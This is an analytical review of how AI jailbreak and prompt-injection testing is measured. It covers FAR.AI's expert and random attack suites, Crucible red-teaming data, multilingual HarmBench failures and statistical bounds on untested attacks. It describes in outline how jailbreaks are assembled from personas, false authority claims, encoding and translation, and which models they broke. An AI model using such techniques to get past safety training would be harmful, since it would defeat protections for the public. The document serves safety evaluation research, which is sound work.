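Correlations like these are most useful for ordinary models and attacks drawn from the same sources as those studied. An evaluator with little time could use them to decide which of many models to examine first, or which two of five similar attacks to drop. Even then, the sample of models matters. *RobustBench* had reported that robustness on ordinary pictures predicted robustness on altered ones. Li and colleagues object that this finding was based on only 39 models with similar designs and three kinds of altered pictures, too narrow a sample for reliable predictions.

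A wide sample can mislead in the opposite way. If it includes many weak models, most of the correlation may come from the difference between weak and strong models, but buyers usually have to choose among strong ones. Li and colleagues found that for some kinds of altered picture, such as those with fog or noise, the correlation became even weaker when they excluded the worst models. Most of the models that did not fit the pattern were among the best. One of them, HAT, ranked 22nd for robustness on ordinary pictures, but its robust accuracy fell by 46 points when the researchers added a common kind of noise, while the average model lost 9.

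Exceptions like this matter much more when an attacker can choose the attack. Suppose robustness scores vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a tested attack predicts each untested one with an $R^2$ of 0.7. The typical prediction error is then about 5.5 points, which is small enough for many purposes. But an attacker with 20 untested attacks will use the one the model does worst against. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the model's score under that attack will on average be about 10 points below the prediction. If one of the 20 works by a mechanism that the tested attack does not involve, as spatial distortion does for models trained against $L_\infty$, the result on the tested attack does not help predict how the model will do against it.

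Tuning a defence to the suite makes results on tested attacks even less predictive of results on untested ones, because the developer is then improving the score rather than the properties that made it predictive. *RobustBench* invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks partly because developers might over-adapt their defences to its standard attack package. A defence can also improve the headline rate without fixing the causes of failure. Damianakis and Psounis report that PIGuard, MELON and Spotlighting each removed some of the specific vulnerabilities discovered by ASPIRE, an agent-testing system, but none reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

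A suite can also provide no basis for prediction. The fixed template that Nasr and colleagues ran on GPT-5 Mini failed against every defence, so its results showed no differences between defences that could be used to predict anything. As models improve and more of them withstand the published attacks, evaluators will increasingly have only correlations from older, weaker models, which they will have to check against attacks that still succeed.

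## Do generated suites find weaknesses that experts miss?

If evaluators could find a model's weaknesses directly, they would depend less on correlations from past results. A program can try combinations of techniques that no specialist would think of, but most will fail. A specialist wastes fewer attempts but may keep returning to the same few ideas. h4rm3l produced stronger jailbreaks than the published ones, and AutoPI succeeded with more techniques than rival searches on one benchmark. However, neither study gave a specialist the same components to work with.

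In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, tested four companies' leading models with two attack suites built from the same list of primitives (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). A program drew one suite at random, and a red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their faults, specified the other.

### One list, two suites

The list has 67 primitives, mostly adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. Twenty-three are core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for example inside an unfinished document that the model has to complete. Another 21 strengthen the attack with additions such as an invented persona or a false claim of authority. Seventeen change the request's form by encoding it, translating it or turning it into a picture. The remaining six are fixed follow-up messages sent after the model's first reply.

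Timm and colleagues call a complete attack a variant. It has one core strategy, any number of strengthening primitives, at most one change of form and an optional follow-up. More than $10^8$ valid variants exist. The random pool has 1,000 of them, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies, with the other components chosen at random. The expert pool has 500, also spread evenly over the core strategies, so the expert decided only what to combine with each strategy, and favoured primitives with a record of success.

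The researchers ran both pools on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each of these five domains. Running every variant on every request would have been too expensive, so they used three stages:

1. Run all 1,500 variants on eight requests from each domain. A variant stays in the test for a particular model and domain if it works on at least four.
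2. Run the survivors on 24 new requests from that domain. A variant stays in if it works on at least 12.
3. Run the remaining variants on all 72 requests. A variant counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 54 of them, or 75 per cent.

The early stages probably discarded few good attacks. A variant that works on three requests in four has about a 97 per cent chance of passing the first stage. Grading errors may have excluded more. A response counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed. People checked 600 responses and found that the graders had missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes and wrongly passed 2.3 per cent of the failures. At that miss rate, a variant would need to work on about 98 per cent of requests to score 75. The miss rate may differ for the strongest variants, because the researchers chose which responses to check partly by how the graders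 had scored them. Even so, the published counts are probably too low.

### From counts to rates

The table counts jailbreak variants that were universal in at least one domain. The expert pool produced many more of these even though it was half the size, so the raw counts understate its advantage.

| Model | Random pool (of 1,000) | Rate | Expert pool (of 500) | Rate | Expert rate ÷ random rate |
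|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 6.3% | 385 | 77.0% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.8% | 231 | 46.2% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | – |

FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), combines the two pools and reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These totals depend on pool size. If each pool had contained 750 variants, the same rates would have given Grok a total of about 625, even though the model would have been no weaker.

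The threshold of 75 per cent also magnifies the difference between the pools. Suppose success rates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points in both pools, and the mean is 40 per cent for random variants and 70 per cent for expert ones. About 4 per cent of the random variants and 40 per cent of the expert ones would then exceed the threshold. The expert pool would have ten times the share of universal jailbreaks, although its average success rate would be less than twice as high.

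The expert pool's 385 successes against Grok represent fewer than 385 separate weaknesses. The expert used the same favoured primitives with one core strategy after another, so many of the successes are closely related. Timm and colleagues discount variants that share primitives when they estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, but not when they count successes.

The random pool was less effective than the expert's choices, but it was a better sample because its result generalises to other variants drawn by the same procedure. An estimated 6.3 per cent of such variants would be universal against Grok 4.5, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The expert's 77 per cent describes 500 choices by one person, and another red-teamer might have scored much higher or lower.

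### Did the expert find different weaknesses?

Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points as random search, but more effectively. They calculated each pool's average success rate in each of the five domains for Grok and Gemini, which gave ten pairs of figures. The Spearman rank correlation between the two pools was 0.93, meaning that the expert's attacks tended to do relatively well where random attacks did.

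With only two models, such a correlation can be high even if the pools exploit different weaknesses. If both pools did better against Grok than against Gemini in every domain, and the order of the domains within each model was random, the expected correlation would still be 0.76. Filters may also have raised the correlation. Even without a jailbreak, the companies' systems blocked between 81 and 100 per cent of the biology requests before the two models could answer. A filter that stops both kinds of attack would give both pools low success rates on biology, whatever weaknesses they exploit.

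The domains are also topics, like the categories in Helm and colleagues' study, rather than attack methods, so the correlation could be high even if random search succeeded mainly with encoded text and the expert mainly with role-play.

Results for individual primitives are more direct evidence. The random pool works as an experiment because it includes or omits each primitive independently of the others. The researchers measured a primitive's contribution as the success rate of random variants with it minus the success rate of those without it. The five primitives that the expert used much more often than chance all raised the success rate. Five that the expert left out made little difference or lowered it. For these ten, the results supported the expert's judgement and revealed no useful technique that the expert had missed.

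A comparison of averages can miss a primitive that works only in certain combinations, though. Suppose one primitive raises success by 18 points, but only with a particular encoding that appears in one variant in 18. Its average contribution is a single point, so it looks useless. Generated suites are supposed to be good at finding such unlikely combinations. The researchers could check whether any of the 63 random successes against Grok used a combination that doesn't closely resemble any of the expert's 500.

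Both pools use the same list of 67 primitives, in similar structures and with core strategies in equal proportions, so even perfect agreement between them would not be evidence about techniques missing from the list. The study compares two ways of choosing from that list and does not show whether a different expert or program would have made a better list.

### Ten jailbreaks that random search seems to have missed

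The best example of a weakness that apparently only one method found comes from Grok 4.3, an earlier version of Grok. The expert pool had ten universal jailbreaks for biology on this model. Timm and colleagues credit these to expert guidance, which implies that random search found none despite having twice as many variants, and that an evaluator with only the random suite would have missed a serious failure.

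Random search could easily have missed, by chance, a weakness it was capable of finding, so the expert did not necessarily use a different kind of attack. The expert's ten successes in 500 are a rate of 2 per cent. Against the two models in the table above, the random pool's rate was between a twelfth and a twenty-sixth of the expert's. If the same ratios held for biology on Grok 4.3, the random pool would contain between 0.8 and 1.6 universal jailbreaks on average, and the chance that it contained none would be between 19 and 46 per cent.

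The number of biology jailbreaks fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5, but the expert pool found about as many as before, or more, in each of the other four domains. The random pool found more universal jailbreaks overall. Someone who looked only at biology would have concluded that the new version was safer.

### What both suites left out

Neither pool included attacks that search for a working prompt by revising it in response to the target model's answers. Timm and colleagues excluded these attacks because running them across so many variants and requests would have cost too much. They add that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore good evidence of resistance to fixed combinations of common techniques, but little evidence of resistance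 to an attacker who adapts.

The exclusion also affects the comparison between expert and program. Red-teamers normally read a refusal, guess what caused it and try something else. The expert in this study specified the attacks in advance and did not tailor them to any model or domain, so the results probably understate what a skilled person could do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, adds that the team held some attacks back and describes the results as a floor.

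### People and programs on the same challenges

In other studies, people could adapt their attacks as they went. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website run by the security company Dreadnode. In its 30 language-model challenges, users typically have to extract a secret string. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6 per cent for users working by hand.

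Users chose their own method, so the difference does not show that automation would have helped the manual users. People who write programs to attack a challenge are probably more skilled or determined than the average visitor. The labelling adds to the problem, because Mulla and colleagues initially classed any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, so a visitor who tried five prompts and lost interest counted as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, against 8 for manual ones.

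The automated group includes users who also worked by hand on the same challenge, but this does not explain its lead. Those users succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 76.9 per cent for users who used only automation, so moving them to the manual group would widen the gap. Mulla and colleagues still recommend combining human creativity with automated search. Their figures neither support nor refute this, since people may have tried a second method mainly when a challenge was hard.

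The two methods solved almost the same set of challenges, despite their different success rates. Collectively, users working by hand solved at least 28 of the 30 challenges, and users with automation solved 29. However, far more people worked by hand, which gave that method more chances to succeed. The clearest exception was a challenge called Deeptweak, where all of the roughly 17 people who worked by hand failed, while nine of about 16 with automation succeeded. Squeeze3 was an exception in the other direction, but it is much weaker evidence because only about two people tried automation on it.

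Successful manual attempts were also faster, typically taking 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for successful automated ones. Mulla and colleagues warn that this difference reflects selection too, because few people write a program for a problem they can solve by hand in five minutes.

Success rates per attempt can mislead in the other direction. Nasr and colleagues point out that a program may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person, which lowers its rate even if it finds more weaknesses or finds them sooner. Whether programs or people appear more successful can therefore depend on the denominator.

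### Counting successes and counting kinds

A high success rate can come from using one good attack repeatedly, as Climbing the Hill did with its claims of authority. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found a similar contrast between success and variety when language models tried to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85 per cent of its runs, while GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 56 per cent but followed 98 different paths in 100 runs. The study recommends Gemini Flash-Lite for confirming a known vulnerability and GPT-4o-mini for finding as many routes as possible.

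The study had no human attackers, and different paths may exploit the same weakness after slightly different preparations. Comparing the variety of what people and programs find would require a classification designed by neither side and judges who did not know which side had produced each attack.

Researchers do not agree on simpler measures either. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that red-teaming has no standard definition of success and argues that automation should therefore complement human judgement. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also favours combining the two, saying that manual testing can overlook some kinds of attack and that automation extends coverage. FAR.AI's results only partly support this, because random search tested many more combinations than the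 expert would have chosen but did not reveal a clearly different kind of weakness.

### Weaknesses outside everyone's list

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that comparisons such as Crucible's measure how thoroughly an attacker searches a fixed set of harms. Automated attacks can search that set more thoroughly than experts and still miss whatever the benchmark's designers left out. Gaikwad uses "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the users assumed in a threat model and the system's actual users. Most standard benchmarks are in English and come from teams in a few countries, so Gaikwad expects the omissions to be concentrated in other languages and places.

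To look for such a gap, Gaikwad ran 100 HarmBench requests in English and five other languages on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. One program translated the requests and another labelled the responses safe or unsafe. Gaikwad excluded 25 requests about copyright, because a model that cannot write fluent Yoruba lyrics will fail to reproduce a song in Yoruba even if it doesn't refuse. The table shows the number of unsafe responses to the other 75. Contextual requests come with a passage of background text.

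| Language | Standard (of 50) | Contextual (of 25) | All (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Across the five other languages, 35 of 375 prompts got unsafe responses, or 9.3 per cent. Gaikwad calculates that if the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance only 0.13 per cent of the time. That calculation treats the prompts as independent, but they are the same 75 requests in five languages. A request that gets an unsafe answer in Hindi may well get one in Bengali too, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 375 unrelated requests.

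Comparing English with one language at a time avoids this problem. Eight requests got an unsafe answer in Swahili but not in English, and none showed the reverse. If language made no difference, each of those eight would have been equally likely to get its unsafe answer in either language, and the chance of all eight getting it in Swahili would be 1 in 256. For Tagalog, with five such requests, the chance is 1 in 32. The difference is therefore probably more than luck, even without combining the languages.

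The difference between the five languages and English may still come from the measuring tools. A labelling program that wrongly flagged 9 per cent of safe answers in the five languages and none in English would produce the same result even if the model were equally safe in every language. Gaikwad acknowledges that nobody fluent in the languages checked the labels, and that the 24 per cent rate for contextual requests in Yoruba is based on six responses that no Yoruba speaker has read.

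Translation errors are another possible cause. Gaikwad compared two translation programs and found that keeping only requests on which they broadly agreed changed no language's rate by more than 2.4 points. Gaikwad also argues that the figures are a lower bound, because machine translation removes slang, religious references and other local signals that an attack can rely on. This is plausible, but bad translation could also raise the count by garbling a request or its background passage and confusing the model or the labelling program. Two-thirds of the unsafe responses came from the contextual requests, which had more text to mistranslate.

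The test covers only one small model, so it cannot show how large the gap is in the leading commercial systems. Gaikwad presents it as an existence proof, which anyone can repeat on a laptop in about two hours. Gaikwad also cites MM-ART, an automated method that found up to 195 per cent more safety failures in non-English conversations than in English ones. But that figure compares multi-turn non-English conversations with single-turn English ones, so language may account for only part of the increase.

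These experiments also show that automation can find failures in other languages once someone includes those languages in the search. FAR.AI's list includes translation, so a program combining its primitives could reach some of the same failures. Gaikwad says a program cannot detect that a list lacks such an entry. The translated HarmBench test does not examine this claim, because every harm in it was already on HarmBench's English list. Gaikwad's argument also concerns harms that people elsewhere would recognise but the list's designers would not.

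### The lesson from cryptography

Gaikwad supports the wider argument mainly with history. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by the strength of their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that criminals had exploited faulty implementations, installation mistakes and weaknesses in the banks' procedures, but had almost never broken the mathematics. Later researchers showed that an attacker could recover a secret key by measuring how long a computation took or how much power it used, or could break a system by causing hardware errors. Gaikwad notes that decades of improvement in automated codebreaking had produced none of these attacks.

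The case is strong evidence that a field can test one kind of attack thoroughly while missing the kinds that matter most, but weaker evidence that only outsiders can correct this. The papers that introduced timing and hardware-fault attacks appeared at two leading cryptography conferences, so cryptographers were at least willing to consider such work. Expertise in a neighbouring subject, such as electronics, may have mattered more than being an outsider.

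Gaikwad's medical example shows more clearly why the choice of test population matters. Pulse oximeters measure blood oxygen through the skin, and manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device read as normal. More readings from light-skinned volunteers would have made the calibration more precise without revealing the error.

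Gaikwad names three findings that would count against the argument:

- An automated attacker restricted to an English-centred list of harms discovers harms specific to other places as often as evaluators from those places do.
- The harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread randomly across languages and countries.
- Reports of real incidents reach developers equally well in every language, and developers deal with non-English harms as quickly as English ones.

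The translated HarmBench test addresses only the second finding. The third finding matters because developers could close the gap by learning from failures after release. But Gaikwad argues that incident databases rely mainly on English-language news, so developers are less likely to learn about harms to people whom that news rarely covers.

The first condition is too easy a test of Gaikwad's argument, because a program restricted to a list can hardly be expected to find what the list omits. A fairer test would use a language model that is allowed to propose new entries. Pu and colleagues do something similar when they reward their model for suggesting operations outside its dictionary. Evaluators could give the same English list to that model and to people from the places where a company plans to release its system, ask both which harms are missing, and test which suggestions produce real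 failures.

Gaikwad proposes something similar, measuring how efficiently an attacker searches a stated threat model separately from how quickly evaluators discover categories of harm that nobody had catalogued. FAR.AI's comparison of its two pools addresses only search efficiency, since neither pool could add a primitive. Discovery is harder to score because, like coverage, it depends on how finely someone divides the categories.

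## Can the untested part be estimated from the tested part?

Evaluators who drew their attacks at random can estimate how often further draws would succeed, including draws of attacks they have never run. Ecologists similarly use the butterflies in their traps to estimate how many species they have not caught. Evaluators can apply ecologists' methods to attack suites only if the sampling meets certain conditions.

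### What a clean result rules out

Suppose each randomly drawn attack has the same unknown probability $p$ of success. The chance that $n$ independent draws all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The success rate at which this chance is exactly 5 per cent is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above $3/n$, a clean result would occur less than 5 per cent of the time, so $3/n$ is a 95 per cent upper limit on the rate.

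In FAR.AI's test, none of the 1,000 random variants was a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the upper limit is 0.3 per cent of draws. If the variants were sampled uniformly from a space of $10^8$, anywhere from zero to 300,000 of the variants in that space could work.

The figure of 300,000 assumes that the program was equally likely to pick any variant. Timm and colleagues instead gave each of the 23 core strategies an equal share of the pool, about 43 variants. If some strategies allow many more valid combinations than others, 0.3 per cent of draws does not correspond to 0.3 per cent of variants. The limit still holds for the average success rate across strategies, but one strategy could succeed much more often than the average. For one strategy with 43 failures and no successes, the limit is 6.7 per cent. That strategy could work about once in 15 draws while the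 other 22 never worked, and the average would still be below 0.3 per cent.

The limit also covers only jailbreaks that the graders would have recognised, and they missed 23.6 per cent of real successes. Suppose a variant truly works on 90 per cent of requests and the graders miss successes independently at that rate. Its average score would be about 69 per cent, and it would reach the 75 per cent threshold only about 15 per cent of the time. A thousand clean draws would then be consistent with up to about 2 per cent of variants being this effective. The miss rate for Claude and GPT models is unknown, because the people checking the graders found no real successes among 200 responses from earlier versions.

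### Putting a price on a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues also convert their results into the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They imagine an attacker who takes candidates in random order and tries each on eight requests. If a candidate works on at least half of them, the attacker tests it on more, up to a total of 103, and stops at the first one that proves universal. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

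$$\text{cost} = c \times m \times \frac{n}{W} \times D ,$$

where $c$ is the price of one attempt, $m$ is the average number of attempts per candidate and $n$ is the number of candidates. $W$ is the expected number of candidates that would pass both tests, and $D$ is a correction for near-duplicates. If nothing works, $W$ is zero and the cost is infinite, so Timm and colleagues replace $W$ with 3, following the rule of three. This produces their figure of more than $14,200.

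The table compares this attacker with one who skips the first test and tries every candidate on all 103 requests.

| Model and domain | With the eight-request test | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, chemical | $102 | $719 |
| Grok 4.5, cyber | $206 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, chemical | $307 | $3,300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cyber | $581 | $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5, every domain | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
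| GPT-5.6 Sol, every domain | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The quick test cuts the cost of breaking Grok and Gemini by a factor of 5 to 11 but doesn't change the bound for Claude and GPT. The formula implies that it should lower the bound, because if almost no candidate passes the test, the attacker makes about eight attempts per candidate instead of 103. If $14,200 is right without the test, the bound with it should be nearer $1,100. The bound is also the same for every model, although the formula uses each model's own prices.

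Timm and colleagues write that, if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95 per cent confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. This does not follow from the formula, which gives an average cost. With 1,000 clean draws, the rule of three implies that a random searcher would need at least 334 candidates on average. But at a success rate of 0.3 per cent, the chance of succeeding within the first 334 is

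$$1-(1-0.003)^{334} \approx 0.63 .$$

Most attackers facing that success rate would therefore spend less than the stated minimum. Their chance of having found nothing would stay at 95 per cent or higher only through the first 17 candidates, which would cost about $720. The data support a weaker claim, that with 95 per cent confidence the average cost to such attackers is at least $14,200.

Even the weaker claim applies only to someone who draws fixed variants at random and already has FAR.AI's tools. If the expert's 12-fold and 26-fold advantages on Grok 4.5 and Gemini also held for Claude and GPT, an expert's average cost could be as low as $550 to $1,200. Nobody knows whether they hold, because both pools failed on Claude and GPT.

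The correction $D$ reflects the similarity of the successful variants. For variants $u$ and $v$, the overlap $\rho_{uv}$ is the number of primitives they share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out any that every variant contains. If $w_v$ is variant $v$'s chance of passing both tests, the effective number of distinct successes is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_v w_v\right)^2}{\sum_u\sum_v w_u w_v \rho_{uv}} .$$

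Ten equally good variants with no overlap count as ten. If every pair has an overlap of 0.5, they count as $100/55$, or about 1.8, and the estimated cost rises by a factor of 5.5.

That increase is hard to justify for an attacker who searches at random. If ten of 1,000 candidates work, the attacker will find one of them after trying about 91 candidates on average, however similar the ten are. The effective number is more useful for estimating how many jailbreaks would still work if the company blocked one of them. The effective number doesn't affect the $14,200 figure because there are no successes to compare.

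### Kinds of success not yet seen

Evaluators who have found some successful attacks may want to know how likely the next attack is to succeed in a new way. That probability is the missing mass. I. J. Good published an estimate of it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If $f_1$ kinds have appeared exactly once in $n$ draws, the Good-Turing estimate is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) uses the word "bananas" as a sample of seven letters. Two letters, b and s, appear once, so the estimated chance that the next letter will be new is 2/7. This works because if each of the seven letters is removed in turn, the removed letter is missing from the other six in only two cases, the b and the s.

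Suppose a red team tries 1,000 random attacks, 60 succeed, and judges sort the successes into 12 mechanisms, five of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next random attack will succeed through a new mechanism is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5 per cent. If the next attack does succeed, the estimated chance that it uses a new mechanism is about 5 in 60, or 8 per cent. Both estimates would fall to zero if another judge decided that the five rare mechanisms were versions of common ones. The first estimate would also be zero if none of the 1,000 attacks succeeded, although by the rule of three up to 0.3 per cent of such attacks might still work.

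*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this method to fuzzing, which tries to crash software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Each route through the software's code counts as a species. Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on an image-reading library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 routes had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new route was therefore 7 in a million, or 1 in 142,000. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. AFL had found no crashes, and since a crash would count as a new species, Böhme treats the estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next input will cause one.

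Estimating the total number of routes was harder. Böhme used a formula that adds $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number already found, where $f_2$ is the number of routes seen exactly twice. This gave about 6,370 routes at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392, and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was apparently about 18 per cent too high, and the 24-hour estimate was lower than the number AFL later found.

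AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and alters them further, so it does not draw its inputs from a fixed distribution. Böhme found that the estimates still worked fairly well for six programs but could miss sudden discoveries. Ten minutes into the run on the image library, AFL had exercised 70.5 per cent of the program's statements. Böhme's method predicted 71.7 per cent at 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3 per cent. An adaptive attacker who finds one promising jailbreak and builds on it could cause a similar jump. Böhme also notes that every statistical claim covers only inputs that AFL can generate.

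*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same fraction to people testing software before its release. If each observation is one user's encounter with a defect, the number of defects seen once divided by the number of encounters estimates how often users will meet new ones. Because the data come from users, the estimate describes real use rather than a fuzzer's random inputs. By the same reasoning, a company's logs of real jailbreak attempts would be better evidence about its attackers than random combinations of primitives. The logs would have to record every attempt, because a list with one entry per kind of jailbreak would make each kind look as if it had occurred once.

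The fraction is an upper bound only on average, despite the paper's title. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3 per cent and the true missing mass averaged 27.7 per cent. The estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53 per cent of samples. An evaluator who wants a bound that holds 95 per cent of the time has to add a margin for chance, as the paper acknowledges.

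### Predicting a longer search

*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes three quantities that people often confuse. The first, missing mass, is the probability that the next draw will be of an unseen kind. The second is the number of new kinds that will turn up in a given number of further draws, and estimating it is the unseen species problem. The third, which is harder to estimate, is the total number of kinds that exist. Users of an attack suite may care about all three, but a good estimate of one does not guarantee a good estimate of another.

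The unseen species problem goes back to Alexander Corbet, a naturalist who spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on, and he asked how many new species two more years would bring. Orlitsky and colleagues recount the answer that Good and Toulmin later gave, which adds and subtracts these numbers in turn:

$$118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + \dots - 12 + 6 = 75.$$

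This formula works well for a second search no longer than the first. For longer searches, its terms grow rapidly and the prediction becomes useless. Orlitsky and colleagues found better formulas and proved that, without further assumptions, accurate prediction is possible only for a second search up to about $\log n$ times as long as the first, where $n$ is the size of the first. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, so a red team with 1,000 random attacks might predict the results of several thousand more, but not of $10^8$.

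Going further requires an assumption about how rare the unseen kinds are. Eriksson assumes that their frequencies follow a power law, a pattern with many very rare kinds. If a search has found $S$ kinds, $f_1$ of them once, the predicted number of new kinds in a further search $r$ times as long is

$$S\left((1+r)^{\alpha}-1\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{f_1}{S}.$$

Suppose 1,000 attacks reveal 40 kinds of success, ten of which appear only once. Then $\alpha$ is 0.25, and 99,000 further attacks should reveal about 86 more kinds. If 20 of the 40 had appeared only once, the prediction would be 360 more. A few disputed classifications in the original sample could therefore make the long-range prediction several times larger or smaller, even if the power law is correct.

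Random draws also reveal little about weaknesses hidden behind an obstacle. Eriksson gives an extreme case in which all the animals live in one cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none. Similarly, if a fault on a program's sign-in screen stops every user, testers will report that fault many times and no others. No defect will have appeared just once, so the estimated missing mass will be zero. Once the developers fix the fault, users may run into a dozen others. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that their estimate automatically covers defects hidden behind other defects, but they limit it to the software in its current state, which normally changes as developers repair what testers report.

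An AI company's filters can act as this kind of obstacle. In FAR.AI's tests without jailbreaks, filters rejected every request before Claude Fable 5 could answer. A trick that got past the filters might make many other techniques work at once, and sampled attacks that the filters blocked cannot show how many.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

An upper limit does not show how strongly a clean result favours one view of a model over another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. If an unsafe model produces harmful output on a share $p$ of prompts and an acceptable one on half that share, the ratio for $n$ clean prompts is

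$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n .$$

AdvBench has 520 prompts. If $p$ is 1 per cent, the unsafe model has about a 0.5 per cent chance of a clean result and the acceptable one about a 7.4 per cent chance, so a clean result shifts the odds about 14-fold towards the acceptable model. If $p$ is 0.1 per cent, the chances are 59 per cent for the unsafe model and 77 per cent for the acceptable one, so a clean result shifts the odds only about 1.3-fold.

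The table gives the number of clean prompts that Kaur calculates for three standards of evidence.

| Standard | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% chance that an unsafe model passes | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The entry of 299 is close to the 300 that the rule of three gives in reverse (3 divided by 0.01). The right standard depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the two views are equally likely at the start, Kaur's rule requires a hundredfold shift.

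Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the strongest evidence that a test of feasible size can provide. If an acceptable model produces harmful output half as often as an unsafe one, 100,000 trials without harmful output cannot even double the odds that a model is the acceptable one when the unsafe model's harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. If the acceptable model never produced harmful output, that threshold would be about 0.7 in 100,000. In both cases, larger benchmarks are an impractical way to rule out very rare failures.

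Kaur applied these calculations to eight public suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Seven had the 299 prompts needed at a 1 per cent harm rate, but none had the 2,995 needed at 0.1 per cent. Comparing the safety of two models is harder. The suites had a 15 to 59 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, and an 80 per cent chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for every suite, so the audit compares only their sizes. One of the eight, XSTest, contributes 250 safe prompts that test whether models refuse too often.

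The nominal size may be misleading because benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that resists one prompt tends to resist others from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results within a template, 1,000 prompts give roughly as much information as 294 independent ones. The rule-of-three limit then rises from 0.3 to about 1 per cent.

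When two harm rates are compared, a successful attack can also count as evidence for the lower one. In 520 prompts, about five failures would be expected at a 1 per cent harm rate and between two and three at 0.5 per cent, so a single failure is about seven times as likely at the lower rate. This reasoning makes sense if harm depends on how often ordinary requests go wrong, but not if an attacker can reuse the one prompt that worked. Kaur therefore asks separately whether a model can produce an output at all, and treats one reproduced failure as strong evidence that it can and clean results as almost no evidence that it cannot.

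### Attacks that tell safe models from unsafe ones

Kaur's formula also applies to skilled and adaptive attacks. Let $q_1$ be the probability that an attack succeeds on an unsafe model and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds on an acceptable one. One failed attack has a likelihood ratio of $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$. If $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, a failure is nine times as likely with an acceptable model. An ordinary benchmark testing for a 0.1 per cent harm rate would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence. If both probabilities are 0.9, the ratio is 1 and a failure provides no evidence.

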